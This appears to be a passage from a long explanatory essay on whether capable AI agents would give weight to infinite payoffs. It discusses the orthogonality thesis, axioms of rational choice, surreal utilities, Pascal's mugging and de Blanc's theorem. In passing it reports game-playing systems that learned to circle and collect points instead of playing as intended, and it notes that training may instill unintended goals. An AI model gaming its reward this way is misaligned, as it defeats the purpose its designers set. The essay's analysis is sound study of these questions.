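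Bostrom warned that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for someone who knew how to make it intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly warn in their supplement that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instill than others. They think current training methods most easily instill preferences that are complex, weird and unintended. An AI company that tried to train the bridge agent might therefore get an agent that wanted something else.

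Current methods provide some evidence that skill and goals can vary separately. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to maximize a reward that its designers specify. This training can make systems excellent at maximizing very different rewards, including foolish ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle indefinitely, collecting points, instead of playing the game as their designers intended.

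Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills no matter which reward it was trained on. A single reward for a bridge still standing in 2040 might be a poor way to teach an agent physics, because it would come only once and years too late. The agent's designers would probably have to use other rewards before then, which might give it other goals.

Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning and general problem-solving may depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, the training that makes AI systems highly capable may also tend to give them something like human moral concerns, and a concern for infinite outcomes might come with these. That would make indifferent agents rarer but not impossible.

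### Wouldn't an intelligent agent question its goal?

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that a common case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its premises are that people may build superintelligent AI and lose control of it, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon accept the first premise if it refers to general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. They accept the second if it refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. But the conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises.

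Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Defenders of the argument expect the program to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop there, since a program that can reason about so much beyond the board should also be able to realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. Similarly, a bridge agent clever enough to understand politics, cosmology and human happiness might realize that some things matter more than a bridge.

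Dung replies that an agent may be able to reconsider its goal and still have no motive to change it. If the bridge agent considered adopting the goal of making endless happiness as probable as possible, it would predict that its future self would pay the stranger and that the bridge's chance of standing would fall from 97% to 70%. Judged by its present goal, that result is worse, so it would keep its present goal. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse the pill because he doesn't want people to die.

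One of Müller and Cannon's own examples also supports this reply. They compare general intelligence to a general who withdraws from a battle because she sees that this will help her win the war. She thinks beyond the battle and changes her plan, but she still wants to win the war. Similarly, the bridge agent can think far beyond the cables, abandon any number of plans, and still want the bridge to stand.

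The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people seem to revise even their deepest goals. Dung suggests that people's final goals may instead be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. That seems doubtful, since people have starved themselves to death for political causes. He more plausibly suggests that the process that gives an AI its final goals may be separate from its reasoning, even if the two are mixed together in people.

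Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is all the bridge agent needs. Their objection to the AI risk argument could succeed without showing that capable agents must value infinity, because even if every general intelligence revised its goals, the new goals might not give infinite outcomes any special weight. They list ten thoughts that a purely instrumental Go program would supposedly miss, such as that keeping promises is better than breaking them, and none is about infinity.

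### Learning what counts as a bridge

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that an agent with a complicated goal can't avoid reasoning about what its goal should be. Even "maximize paperclips" doesn't settle whether to count staples, clips only 20 nanometers long, or clips that nobody could ever use because all the paper has been turned into more clips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the agent has to learn the details of its goal.

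Learning a final goal raises a problem. If an agent has a standard for judging whether it has learned the goal correctly, that standard seems to be its real final goal, and if it has no standard, changing the goal is arbitrary. Petersen proposes that the agent look for coherence among its possible goals and its beliefs about the world. It would see no sharp line between its own goals and those of its future selves or its designers. Since the designers' goals are connected with other people's, the agent would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning.

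The bridge agent faces similar questions. Its makers may not have said whether a bridge still counts as standing if it is closed to traffic, or if a replacement has been built in the same place. The agent might settle these questions by asking why people wanted the bridge. If it also adopted those people's other goals, it could acquire a concern for infinite outcomes from anyone who had one. On Petersen's argument, an agent with a finite goal could therefore come to face Pascal's wager, although the concern would come from people and the agent would have to weigh it against everyone else's goals.

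But the agent can learn what its makers meant by "stand" without wanting everything else they want. A translator who is unsure what a word means may study the author's life and opinions without adopting those opinions. There is no sharp line between an agent's goals and its makers' goals, but that doesn't give the agent a reason to adopt all of theirs.

Petersen also admits that his argument may fail for goals simple enough to specify in advance. He imagines a paperclip defined by its alloy, shape and size, with a tolerance for each. An engineer could define the bridge agent's goal in the same way, such as a steel deck at given coordinates that can bear 40 tonnes on January 1, 2040. Petersen estimated a chance of about 30% that superintelligent agents would automatically be ethical.

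### When it pays to change goals

An agent may sometimes get more of what it wants by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AGI that wants a woman called Alice to be nice and promises to reward her if she is. Alice foresees that the AGI would gain nothing by rewarding her once she has been nice, so she is mean. If the AGI could visibly change its utility function so that it disliked breaking promises, Alice would trust it and be nice, and the AGI would get more of what it originally wanted.

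In most cases where an agent changes its own utility function, three conditions are likely to hold. The agent expects the change to serve its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can observe at least part of its utility function. How much of its original goal the agent gives up depends on its environment. An agent far more powerful than any other has no need to change. An agent with a few powerful neighbors would probably change somewhat. In fierce competition among equals, agents might abandon nearly all of their original goals and converge on almost the same utility function, one suited to influencing the others.

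Miller and colleagues present this as a challenge to what they call the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in any given environment. They don't challenge the weak form, that for nearly any such pair there is some environment where the two can be combined. Yudkowsky also distinguishes strong and weak forms, but his distinction doesn't involve environments.

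Suppose the bridge agent needs a town council's permission to work on the bridge, and the council doesn't trust it. The agent might give itself a dislike of breaking promises, but the dislike wouldn't need to be infinite. Breaking a promise could gain it at most 1 unit of utility, the difference between a collapsed bridge and a standing one, so a penalty of 2 units would always deter it.

The council might still insist on dealing only with agents that dread an infinite punishment, which would put an indifferent agent at a disadvantage unless it changed. But a council could just as well insist on agents that love paperclips. Other agents' demands can make almost any goal useful, not just avoiding infinite punishment.

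### Pain on Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those on future Tuesdays. On Tuesdays he minds pain as much as anyone, but when he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. Parfit thought this pattern of concern was irrational.

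Some moral realists, who think that certain things are objectively good or bad, argue that if goals can be irrational, an extremely intelligent agent should recognize an irrational goal and drop it. They think an agent that can discover mathematical truths should also be able to discover truths about value. On this view, a superintelligent bridge agent would eventually realize that bridges matter less than happiness. Someone who thinks infinite happiness matters infinitely more than anything finite could add that the agent would realize this too.

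Bostrom replies that the man with the odd attitude to Tuesdays could still be excellent at prediction and planning. He might lack some sensitivity to reasons that full rationality requires without being unintelligent. If all superintelligent agents were fully rational in the realist's sense, none would share his attitude, but Bostrom's thesis is only about intelligence.

A realist can respond that recognizing a moral truth moves an agent to act on it. Dung examines a version of this argument that he attributes to Häggström. It assumes that moral realism is true, that people can know moral truths, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason, or is motivated, to do it (moral internalism). On these assumptions, a superintelligent agent would know the moral truths and be motivated to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65%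 of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward realism, and about 41% did so for internalism.

Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. A strict internalist would say that she doesn't really judge that she ought to follow it, but wouldn't deny that such a professor could exist. Similarly, the bridge agent could become the world's leading expert on infinite ethics, write that it ought to pay the stranger, and replace the cables anyway. The internalist could call its statement insincere, but the agent would be no worse at looking after the bridge.

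The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. Arbital's entry considers whether the arguments for orthogonality would also show that a highly capable mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. An agent that believed this while building a bridge would order the wrong number of bolts. Not valuing happiness wouldn't cause this kind of mistake. The agent would need to understand what people value to predict their behavior, but it could do this without sharing their values, just as an atheist can predict that a church will be full at Easter.

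The realist's argument also needs the premise that the moral truth requires giving infinite outcomes overriding weight. If it doesn't, a superintelligent agent that discovered the moral truth and acted on it would not give them that weight. A realist could equally believe that there is a limit to how much any outcome matters.

### Is indifference to infinity arbitrary?

Even if indifference to infinite value doesn't make an agent less capable, it might be as arbitrary as indifference to future Tuesdays. Parfit's man cares about pain but ignores it when it will fall on a future Tuesday, though the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad pain is. His preferences are also inconsistent over time. On one reading, which Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, takes from the philosopher Sharon Street, they change at midnight, so his earlier and later selves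 want conflicting things.

Petersen retells Street's story of Hortense, who has the same attitude. She schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anesthetic. Because she knows she will be horrified on the day, she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen argues that this is a failure of instrumental rationality even by Bostrom's standards, since Bostrom holds that agents generally have reason to keep their final goals from changing. Petersen may be right about Hortense, who wastes a lot of effort overcoming her own resistance.

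The bridge agent has neither of these faults. It doesn't value happiness, so it isn't making an exception for infinite amounts of it. Its goal in 2035 is the same as its goal in 2030, so it never has to work against itself. Finite projects often have an end date, and 2040 resembles the end of a builder's guarantee, even though it may look as arbitrary as a Tuesday.

Many human goals concern particular people or things. Parents want their own children to do well, and a mason may spend years on one cathedral without wanting to build as many cathedrals as possible. We don't usually consider these people irrational, let alone unintelligent. Someone might object that goals, like good scientific theories, shouldn't contain arbitrary distinctions. A goal that names one bridge and one date would do badly by this standard, but so would these human goals.

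An agent could also be indifferent to infinity in a much stranger way. Suppose its utility is the number of happy people if that number is finite, and 0 if it is infinite. It values a trillion happy people a thousand times as much as a billion, but it would rather have one happy person than infinitely many. This is much like indifference to future Tuesdays, because the agent cares about something and then stops caring at a point that has no clear connection to why it cared.

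The satiable agent, which places an upper limit on the total value of paperclips, falls somewhere in between. It always prefers more paperclips, but someone had to decide that a million would be worth half the maximum, and a billion might have worked just as well.

The agent that gives infinitely many happy people a utility of 0 has extremely arbitrary preferences, which may be a fault. But, as in Bostrom's reply to Parfit, this agent could still be superb at prediction and planning. It would use those skills to keep the number of happy people finite.

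## Do the axioms of rational choice require infinite values?

An agent that gives no weight to infinite outcomes might predict and plan very well and still break some rule of rational choice. Lučiūnas relied on a definition of a rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility, and he thought any such agent would have to pursue infinite rewards. The usual justification for maximizing expected utility is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. But an agent that meets the theorem's conditions can't assign infinite utility to anything, which counts against Lučiūnas's view.

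### The four axioms

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences between gambles. A gamble lists some possible outcomes and gives each a probability. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, applies the theorem to AI systems and gives its four conditions, or axioms. In words, they are:

- **Completeness:** Given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
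- **Transitivity:** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** Suppose one gamble gives A with some probability and otherwise C, and another gives B with the same probability and otherwise C. If the agent prefers A to B, it prefers the first gamble.
- **Continuity:** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p that makes "A with probability p, otherwise C" exactly as good as B.

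If an agent satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function that gives each outcome an ordinary real number, and the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Conversely, any agent that maximizes the expected value of such a function satisfies the axioms.

The bridge agent satisfies continuity. It assigns an expected utility of 0.97 to replacing the cables, 0.90 to repainting and 0.70 to paying the stranger. If it replaced the cables with probability 20/27, or about 74%, and otherwise paid the stranger, the bridge's chance of standing would be 0.90, so the agent would value this gamble and repainting equally.

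Continuity can look wrong when C is terrible. Most people prefer $20 to $10, and $10 to death, but would say they'd never risk death for an extra $10. Yet people drive across town to save $10, which slightly raises their chance of dying that day. Their choices suggest that they accept some probability of death for a small gain.

### Why infinite utility breaks continuity

Suppose A has infinite utility, B and C have finite utilities b and c, and b is greater than c.

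1. If p is above zero, the gamble is worth (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × c) = ∞, which is more than b.
2. If p is zero, the gamble is worth c, which is less than b.
3. So no value of p makes the gamble worth exactly b, and continuity fails.

The proof doesn't depend on the arithmetic of ∞. An agent that prefers any chance of A to B goes from liking the gamble less than B to liking it more as soon as the chance of A rises above zero, and is never indifferent between the two. An infinitely bad outcome causes the same problem in reverse, because any chance of it makes a gamble worse than B.

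Using the simple ∞ as a utility also violates independence. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, compare three coin flips that all give infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first gives 10,000, the second gives nothing and the third takes away 10,000. Independence requires an agent to prefer them in that order, but each has an expected utility of ∞, so an agent that compares expected utilities is indifferent among them.

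An agent with infinite utilities violates at least one axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so Lučiūnas can't use the theorem to show that every rational agent must pursue infinite utility. He needs a different reason for saying that an agent with infinite utilities must maximize expected utility.

### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

People usually apply the four axioms to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. The axioms allow unbounded utility. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to each paperclip, and is sure the number of paperclips is finite, satisfies all four because every gamble it has to consider has a finite expected utility.

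Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave a stronger set of seven axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He considered preferences among acts, where an act has some consequence in each possible state of the world. He derived both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from these preferences, rather than assuming the probabilities. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), the first six axioms are enough to give a utility function for acts with finitely many consequences. The seventh deals with acts that have infinitely many. Under this axiom, as *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* explains it, an agent that prefers one act to every consequence of another also prefers the first act to the second.

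The decision theorist Peter Fishburn later showed that Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) includes the bound in its statement of Savage's theorem, which says that preferences satisfy the seven axioms if and only if they maximize the expected value of a bounded utility function.

Suppose an agent's utility has no upper limit. Someone could then offer it the St Petersburg game, with prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in utility.

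1. The agent prefers the game to any single prize. A prize worth 1,000, for example, is worth less than the first 1,001 terms of the game, which contribute 1 each.
2. Now suppose the organizer offers an improved game that pays 3 instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads, and is otherwise the same. The agent prefers the improved game, because it is better half the time and never worse.
3. But every possible consequence of the improved game is a single prize, and the agent prefers the original game to any single prize. By the seventh axiom, it must prefer the original game.

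The agent can't prefer each game to the other, so its utility must have an upper limit. If no prize could be worth more than 100, the original game would be worth about 7.6 and the improved one about 8.1. The agent would then prefer a prize worth 8 to the original game, so the seventh axiom wouldn't apply and there would be no contradiction.

Savage's sixth axiom excludes infinite utility. Suppose an agent prefers B to C. The axiom says that, for any consequence, it must be possible to divide the states of the world into finitely many groups such that the agent would still prefer B after that consequence replaced C in any single group. Because there are finitely many groups, at least one has a positive probability, and putting a consequence with infinite utility there would make the agent stop preferring B.

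A defender of unbounded utility can object that Savage's axioms are too demanding, because they require preferences among all conceivable acts, including games that nobody could ever offer. An agent could have unbounded utility but consider very large payoffs so improbable that every act available to it has a finite expected utility. This agent would violate Savage's axioms only in its attitude to acts it never has to consider. Other proofs show that unbounded utility conflicts with simpler rules about preferring better prospects.

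### Ranked goals

Someone who thinks infinite values can be rational may give up continuity and keep the other axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered this in 1947, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025). In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out how expected utility changes without continuity. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states his result, an agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence still maximizes expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers.

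The agent compares the lists as a dictionary orders words. It looks at the first number in each and considers the second only if the first numbers are equal. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering. Suppose the first number is the chance of endless life and the second is an amount of money:

- A 50% chance of endless life and no money is (0.5, 0).
- A 1% chance of endless life and a million dollars for certain is (0.01, 1,000,000).

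The agent takes the 50% chance of endless life because it is higher than the other option's 1%. This avoids the problem Hájek found in Pascal's wager, where a mere chance of salvation was as good as certain salvation. If both options offered a 50% chance, the agent would choose the one with more money.

But exact ties might be rare, because almost anything an agent does could change the chance of endless life by some tiny amount. The money would then almost never affect its choices. The agent can use the ranking to decide which infinite reward to pursue, but it is as fanatical as before.

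Hausner's theorem allows the list to have only one number. An agent whose list has one number also satisfies continuity, and is an ordinary maximizer of expected utility. So giving up continuity allows infinite values but doesn't require them.

### A patient choosing surgery

Daniel Lehmann, a computer scientist, defends infinite utility with an example that involves no infinite outcome. In Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, a patient can do nothing and die within weeks, or have an operation that leads either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, there is exactly one chance of success at which the patient is indifferent. But some patients might prefer the operation at any chance of success above zero, because a long life seems overwhelmingly better than a few weeks. Lehmann doesn't criticize patients who have a point of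 indifference, but he doesn't think we can dismiss the others as irrational.

He represents their preferences with nonstandard numbers, which the logician Abraham Robinson developed. They include infinite numbers and infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Suppose a long life is worth an infinite number H, a few more weeks are worth 2, and dying on the operating table is worth 1. An operation with one chance in a thousand of success is worth:

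(0.001 × H) + (0.999 × 1) = 0.001H + 0.999

A thousandth of an infinite number is still infinite, so the patient prefers the operation to doing nothing, which is worth 2. But 0.001H is much less than H, so the patient still cares about the chance of success. An operation by a surgeon with a 50% success rate is worth 0.5H + 0.5, and one by a surgeon with a 1% success rate is worth 0.01H + 0.99. The difference is about 98% of the larger amount, so the patient chooses the surgeon with the higher success rate.

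Lehmann's agents ignore a difference if it is infinitesimal compared with the larger of the two amounts. Suppose two surgeons both have a 50% success rate, but when an operation fails, one surgeon's patients live for a few weeks and the other's die at once. Their operations are worth 0.5H + 1 and 0.5H + 0.5. The difference of 0.5 is infinitesimal compared with 0.5H + 1, so a patient who follows this rule is indifferent between the surgeons, despite preferring a few weeks of life to immediate death. This violates independence as well as continuity.

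Lehmann accepts this consequence. In another of his examples, a lottery offers a holiday in Hawaii, and losers get either nothing or a free magazine. He argues that a person who buys a ticket only for the holiday could rationally be indifferent to the magazine. This may accurately describe how people buy lottery tickets, but indifference is a strange policy for an agent that could have the magazine for free, and an agent with ranked goals would take it.

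Lehmann also uses the patient to separate infinite utility from unbounded utility. The economist Robert Aumann had argued that utility must be bounded. Otherwise, for any tiny probability, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, and die if they lost. Aumann found this very unreasonable. Lehmann replies that the argument doesn't apply to his patient, for whom a long life can be both infinitely better than a few weeks and the best possible outcome.

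*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) has a similar result. It changes Savage's sixth axiom to allow utilities that are nonstandard numbers. The utility function still has a ceiling, but the ceiling may be infinite. Dividing every utility by the ceiling doesn't change the agent's preferences. A long life could then be worth 1 and a few weeks of life an infinitesimal amount. An agent with such a utility function would still be fanatical, even though none of its utilities would be above 1. The satiable agent avoids fanaticism because its utilities are both bounded and real-valued.

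### Surreal utilities

Chen and Rubio use a larger number system, the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s. Conway built each number from two sets of earlier numbers, so that it is greater than everything in one set and less than everything in the other. ω (omega) is the simplest infinite surreal number, and it is greater than 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The ordinary rules of arithmetic apply to it, so ω + 1 is greater than ω, half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω is 0.

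With ω in place of ∞, a 50% chance of the infinite reward is worth 0.5ω and a 1% chance is worth 0.01ω, so the agent prefers the 50% chance. The three coin flips from before are now worth 0.5ω + 5,000, 0.5ω and 0.5ω − 5,000, so the agent ranks them in that order, as independence requires.

Gambles that mix infinite gains and losses also get definite values. Barstad's example, which was undefined with ∞ and −∞, is now worth:

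(0.99 × ω) + (0.00001 × −ω) + (0.00999 × f) = 0.98999ω + 0.00999f

This is positive and infinite for any finite utility f, so an agent would choose the gamble over any finite good.

Chen and Rubio also apply their theory to a choice among gods. Zeus rewards only his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everybody, and Apollo rewards atheists and damns the rest. Each reward is worth ω and each damnation −ω. If none of the gods exists, a person has an ordinary life worth 100. If a person gives Zeus a probability of 0.5, Athena 0.3, Apollo 0.1 and no god 0.1, following Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism is worth 0.3ω + 50 and following Zeus only 0.1ω + 50. Chen and Rubio conclude that Pascal's wager makes mathematical sense but that people still have to look at the evidence.

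Surreal utilities don't make the agent any less fanatical. In another of their examples, Theresa thinks it 60% likely that Odin is the true god and 40% likely that Ra is. Each offers an afterlife worth ω. Choosing Odin has an expected value 0.2ω higher than choosing Ra, so no amount of money could persuade her to switch. Likewise, if another reward were worth ω² (ω times ω), any ordinary positive chance of it would outweigh a certainty of ω.

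Hausner drops continuity outright, but Chen and Rubio keep a version of it by allowing probabilities to be surreal numbers too. A point of indifference then exists. For example, a prize worth 5 is exactly as good as a gamble that gives ω with the infinitesimal probability 5/ω and nothing otherwise. Continuity still fails if probabilities must be real numbers.

If an agent gave an infinite reward worth ω an infinitesimal probability such as 3/ω, the chance would be worth only 3, and ordinary goods could outweigh it. Chen and Rubio imagine a man who won't sell his ticket for salvation at any price until strong evidence against it lowers his probability to an infinitesimal. But under Bayes's rule, evidence that multiplies the odds by an ordinary positive number can't make an ordinary probability infinitesimal, or an infinitesimal one ordinary. The agent would have to start with an infinitesimal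 probability, and then no ordinary evidence could make the reward seem likely.

Their theory covers only problems with finitely many possible states of the world, so it doesn't determine how much an agent should pay to play the St Petersburg game.

### Can an agent manage without continuity?

An agent could violate the axioms and still be highly capable. Hibbard considers how each violation would affect an AI system. If its preferences are incomplete, it may be unable to decide between two actions. If they violate transitivity, it may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and be unable to find a best action. But violations of continuity do "not prevent an agent from deciding," because the agent is looking for the action it likes best and doesn't need to know which probability would make it indifferent.

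Hibbard adds that agents violating continuity or independence may change their decisions in unintuitive ways as their probabilities change. An agent with ranked goals might take a million dollars instead of a worthless ticket, then give up the million when it learns that the ticket has one chance in a trillion of bringing endless life. Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably, so the agent's most important decisions might depend on errors in its estimates. Agents without infinite values don't have this practical problem.

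A money-pump argument is meant to show that an agent with certain preferences would pay for something it could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* begins with a professor in 1955 who can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers full to associate and associate to assistant because of the prestige, but prefers assistant to full because the salary is so much higher. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

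Gustafsson thinks that arguments of this kind are compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he finds only "almost a money-pump argument." Suppose an agent would pay $100 for any chance of endless life. A seller who can provide endless life offers the agent a one-in-a-trillion chance of it for $100. The seller will almost certainly keep the money and provide nothing, and could cut the chance to one in a quadrillion without losing the sale. But in return the agent gets a chance that it values at more than $100.

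Whether this is exploitation depends on whether infinite preferences can be rational. The agent has made a good purchase if they can and wasted $100 if they can't, so the argument can't show on its own whether such preferences are rational. It also doesn't support the view that capable agents must have infinite values, since an agent without them would refuse the ticket and keep its money.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

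People who write about AI safety often go further and say that theorems prove a capable agent must maximize expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He takes a coherence theorem to be one showing that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one worse than some other available strategy, unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. He says no such theorem exists.

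An agent with incomplete preferences might avoid making itself worse off without obeying all the axioms. Suppose it has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, but isn't exactly indifferent, because a small raise in Paris wouldn't make it prefer that job. It might swap the Paris job for the Rome one, then swap that for the Paris job at a slightly lower salary, and end up worse off than it began. It could avoid this by never accepting an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down.

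*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects policies of this kind because Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open, not on what the agent turned down earlier. On this assumption, the agent should take the worse Paris job if it has no objection to the swap. Someone who rejects the assumption can say that remembering past offers is a sensible way to avoid losing money.

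One commenter on Thornley's post objected that the same reasoning would show that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because nobody has proved the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, the best-known one. Thornley replied that he was using the definition earlier authors had used. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, makes the disputed claim more precise and says it is false in general.

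The claim might still be roughly right in practice. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the other side of the debate, suggests that a machine intelligence's inconsistencies might be too subtle for people to detect, so it could make sense to treat its preferences as coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a connection between coherence arguments and AI that consistently makes certain favored outcomes more likely. But those outcomes could be as limited as one bridge standing in 2040.

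Lučiūnas's argument fails whether or not capable agents have to satisfy all four axioms. If they do, they can't have infinite utilities, and if they don't, he can't assume that they maximize expected utility. Someone might accept the money-pump arguments for the first three axioms and reject the one for continuity, but Hausner's theorem would then apply, and it allows an agent to have a single, finite measure of value.

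### What each set of axioms allows

| Axioms the agent satisfies | Bounded utility | Unbounded utility | Infinite utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| Savage's seven | Required | Excluded | Excluded |
| The first four without continuity | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Utilities in the first two rows are ordinary real numbers. The bridge agent, the coffee agent and the satiable agent satisfy the axioms in every row as long as they maximize expected utility. Savage's axioms also require them to have preferences among all acts. The paperclip counter satisfies only the axioms in the last row, and only if it replaces the simple ∞ with ranked or surreal values.

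## What happens to an agent that gives weight to unlimited payoffs?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow an agent to have unbounded utility, provided every gamble it considers has a finite expected utility. But an agent can't always choose which gambles it considers, because many of them arise from its own beliefs about the world. If it takes strange hypotheses seriously and puts no limit on how good an outcome can be, those hypotheses can dominate its calculations or prevent them from giving an answer.

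### Steered by tiny differences

In 2007, Yudkowsky worried about an AI that used some practical version of Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that treats each hypothesis as a computer program. Roughly, each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its initial probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The method penalizes a hypothesis for the length of its program but not for its running time or memory use, which leaves the AI open to Pascal's mugging.

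Such an AI could go wrong without ever meeting a mugger. Suppose the paperclip counter, now sure that the number of clips is finite, has to build a factory in either Leeds or York. Ordinary evidence suggests that the Leeds factory would make 10 million clips and the York factory 5 million. The counter also considers two absurd hypotheses. In one, hidden beings give 3^^^^3 clips to anyone who builds in Leeds, and in the other they give the same reward for building in York. The Leeds hypothesis has a probability of 10^−1000. The York hypothesis is twice as likely because its program is one bit shorter, perhaps due to York's shorter name. The two hypotheses together give York an expected advantage of 10^−1000 × 3^^^^3 clips, so the counter builds there despite the 5 million ordinary clips it expects to lose.

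A person would dismiss this as absurd, but Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer chip doesn't check whether its code is reasonable before running it. The agent that gives weight to unlimited payoffs can calculate an answer, but the answer depends on probabilities that nobody could measure. In any world that resembles ours, the agent would also end up with half as many paperclips as it could have had.

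### De Blanc's theorem

Yudkowsky discussed a version of the problem with Peter de Blanc in 2006. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc proved that under certain assumptions an agent can't use expected utility to compare plans.

In his model, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent performs an action, the environment returns a perception, and this continues forever. An environment is a rule that determines each perception from the agent's actions so far. A policy is a rule that the agent uses to choose each action from everything that has happened. The theorem needs three assumptions:

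- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, meaning any environment that a computer program could simulate. A computer could also work out, from the program, a number that this probability never falls below.
- The agent's utility depends only on its perceptions. De Blanc called this perhaps the most questionable assumption, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends, but not about the family and friends themselves.
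- The agent's utility is "computably unbounded". For any number, however large, a program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility.

Consider an agent whose utility is the number of clips that an electronic display shows at the end of its first year. The proof then works as follows:

1. Take any program that outputs a number and stops. Some computable environment repeats everything the agent has seen so far and then makes the display show that number, whatever the agent does.
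2. A computer could calculate a minimum probability for this environment. Dividing 1 by the minimum gives the payoff that would be large enough to make up for the environment's improbability.
3. List all programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. No function that a computer can calculate stays above B(n) forever. If one did, some program could calculate the function's value for its own place in the list and output that value. But B(n) is at least as large as that program's output, so the function wouldn't be above it.
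4. The payoffs needed in step 2 form a function that a computer can calculate, so B(n) overtakes them infinitely often. Each time, there is an environment whose utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1.
5. The agent's expected utility therefore includes infinitely many terms of 1 or more, and their sum is infinite.

For example, suppose the environment in which the display shows 3^^^^3 has a probability of 2^−1000, or about 1 in 10^301. That environment alone adds about 3^^^^3 ÷ 10^301 to the agent's expected utility, and infinitely many other environments each add at least 1.

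De Blanc concluded that every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If the agent's utility is computably unbounded in both directions, expected utility is always undefined. The display never shows a negative number, so every policy has an expected utility of ∞ for the display agent. Running the paperclip factory and burning it down have the same expected utility, because the environments in the proof don't depend on what the agent does.

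Learning more doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer one plan to another. The environments in the proof reproduce everything the agent has seen, so by Bayes's rule its observations can never make them less probable.

De Blanc suggested four ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. One is for the agent's utility to depend on something other than its perceptions, as the paperclip counter's does. The theorem wouldn't apply to that agent, although de Blanc thought the argument might extend to some of these utility functions. Another is to give the agent a utility function that no computer can calculate. His example is an agent that values a series of perceptions according to the length of the shortest program that would produce it. He says this utility is unbounded but gives every policy a finite expected utility. The agent would like to see random noise, and no program could reliably calculate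 how well it was doing.

The agent could instead ignore some computable environments or use a bounded utility function. De Blanc thought a bound might be the simplest solution because it guarantees a finite expected utility.

### A gamble that is worse than itself

Someone could blame de Blanc's result on his assumptions about computable environments. In 2022, Paul Christiano published a short proof that uses none of them and doesn't even assume that the agent has a utility function. He showed that an agent's preferences can't satisfy all three of these conditions:

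- **Antisymmetry:** The agent never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A.
- **Unbounded preferences:** There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. The agent would rather have an even chance of the next outcome, and otherwise nothing, than be certain of the present one.
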